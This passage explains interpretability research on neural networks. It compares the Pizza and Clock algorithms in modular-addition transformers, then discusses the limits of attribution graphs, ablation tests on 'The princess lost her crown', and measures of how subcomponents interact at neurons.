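Model A's symmetricity rules out the Clock but doesn't establish that the model uses the Pizza, because any function of the midpoint alone would score 1. Some of the symmetry was also expected, since Model A's attention treats both positions alike. Zhong and colleagues therefore use symmetricity to exclude the Clock and distance irrelevance to identify the Pizza. When they isolated single circles in Model A, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in its outputs and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. The gap between these figures is stronger evidence than the Pizza formula's good fit, because the formulas differ by only one factor and each fits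 the other's outputs fairly well.

Model B is harder to classify. Its symmetricity of 0.33 is too low for a network that uses only the midpoint, but well above the ideal Clock's 0. With 100 samples, chance would usually move the average by less than 0.1. Zhong and colleagues think some networks are hybrids, with a Clock on some circles and a Pizza on others, and Model B may be partly one of these.

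The two algorithms also don't cover most of the networks. In the main experiments, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later claimed that the released models all use one algorithm, which is another reason for caution. The gradients show that Models A and B respond differently to their inputs, but deciding whether they use two algorithms or two versions of one requires a separate argument.

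### Attribution graphs and computational graphs

Scores between hidden parts have the same limitation. Bushnaq and colleagues used gradient attribution to trace how the subcomponents of their four-layer language model influence one another. The strength of each connection is

derivative × activation of the source × causal importance of the source

They block the gradient through all other subcomponents, so that a connection measures only direct influence. The result is an attribution graph.

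Bushnaq and colleagues argue that explaining an attribution graph differs from explaining the computational graph, which specifies how each value is calculated from earlier ones. One can calculate the output for a new input from a computational graph, but someone with an attribution graph also needs the original model, even to calculate the output for the input the graph describes.

For example, suppose a subcomponent receives p = 2 and q = 3 from two earlier subcomponents. Whether it computes p + q or |p + q|, its value is 5 and the attributions are 2 and 3, which are also the exact ablation effects. If p changes to −6, p + q becomes −3 but |p + q| becomes 3.

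Their graphs for the sentence "The princess lost her crown" show that a tidy graph can be misleading. After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for a small set of subcomponents that could still predict "her". The search left 6 subcomponents when it didn't test partial or adversarial ablations of the rest, and 150 when it did.

| Treatment of the other subcomponents | Probability of "her", graph of 6 | Probability of "her", graph of 150 |
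|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Removed by random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Removed by the most damaging amounts found | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The graph of six subcomponents is easy to read. One path carries gender information from "princess" to "lost", and the other detects a verb that a pronoun might follow. The graph also works when "lady" replaces "princess". But the six subcomponents do not suppress the parts of the model that favour other words, so they predict "her" only when those parts are mostly removed. Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain the larger graph completely, and its result under the most damaging ablations suggests that it is also incomplete.

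### What happens at the neurons

For some connections, it is easy to work out the computation from the attributions. The matrices that produce queries, keys, values and the inputs to neurons add up contributions from earlier subcomponents, apart from a normalisation step. The matrices that read from neurons or attention heads are harder to interpret. Each neuron can respond to any combination of the subcomponents that feed it, so in the worst case a researcher would have to study all of them together.

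Bushnaq and colleagues expect something simpler on theoretical grounds. If a layer contains one circuit for the location of the Eiffel Tower and another for adding months, interaction between them could cause wrong answers, so training should discourage it. Related subcomponents would still interact, and so would the few that are active almost everywhere.

To test this, they estimated the interaction between each pair of subcomponents by multiplying how much the two write to the same neurons by how much they are active and important at the same time. They scaled the result so that each subcomponent's interaction with itself is 1. The measure isn't symmetric. If two subcomponents are always equally active and write to a single neuron with weights of 2 and 1, their interaction is ½ relative to the stronger one and 2 relative to the weaker one, because the stronger one largely determines how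 the neuron responds.

In the model's first layer, most values were far below 1. Many of the large values were within groups of related subcomponents or involved a few subcomponents that interacted with nearly everything. The second layer had many more strong interactions, and the researchers suspect that flaws in their decomposition of that layer are part of the reason.

These results are encouraging but preliminary, and the researchers call the measure crude. The overlap is the same for a neuron that computes ReLU(p + q) and one that computes ReLU(p + q − 1), although if p and q are always 0 or 1, the first adds them and the second is an AND gate. A high value therefore shows where an interaction could occur, but not what it computes. Low values are more useful, since two subcomponents that share no neurons can't interact within that layer.

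### Strength without a description

One reply is that attribution was never meant to describe a computation. In a forum discussion, a developer of the Local Interaction Basis said that, to find modules, they had wanted a well-founded measure of how strongly two features interact, not an account of what the interaction does. Averaging over a dataset loses the details of an interaction but can preserve its strength, which is a single number. Another participant worried that a search for general patterns would miss behaviour specific to particular cases.

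The reply is sound for its stated purpose. Sorting features into modules requires knowing which connections are strong, and a researcher with thousands of subcomponents needs a way to decide which to study first. The reply is also compatible with the argument about computational graphs. Bushnaq is the first author of both papers, and the later one still recommends attribution graphs as a basic picture of how information flows.

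Even a connection's strength depends on the inputs used to measure it. If a ReLU is off for every sampled input, a connection through it has a measured strength of zero, but that connection could be the most important one in the network on inputs that turn the ReLU on.
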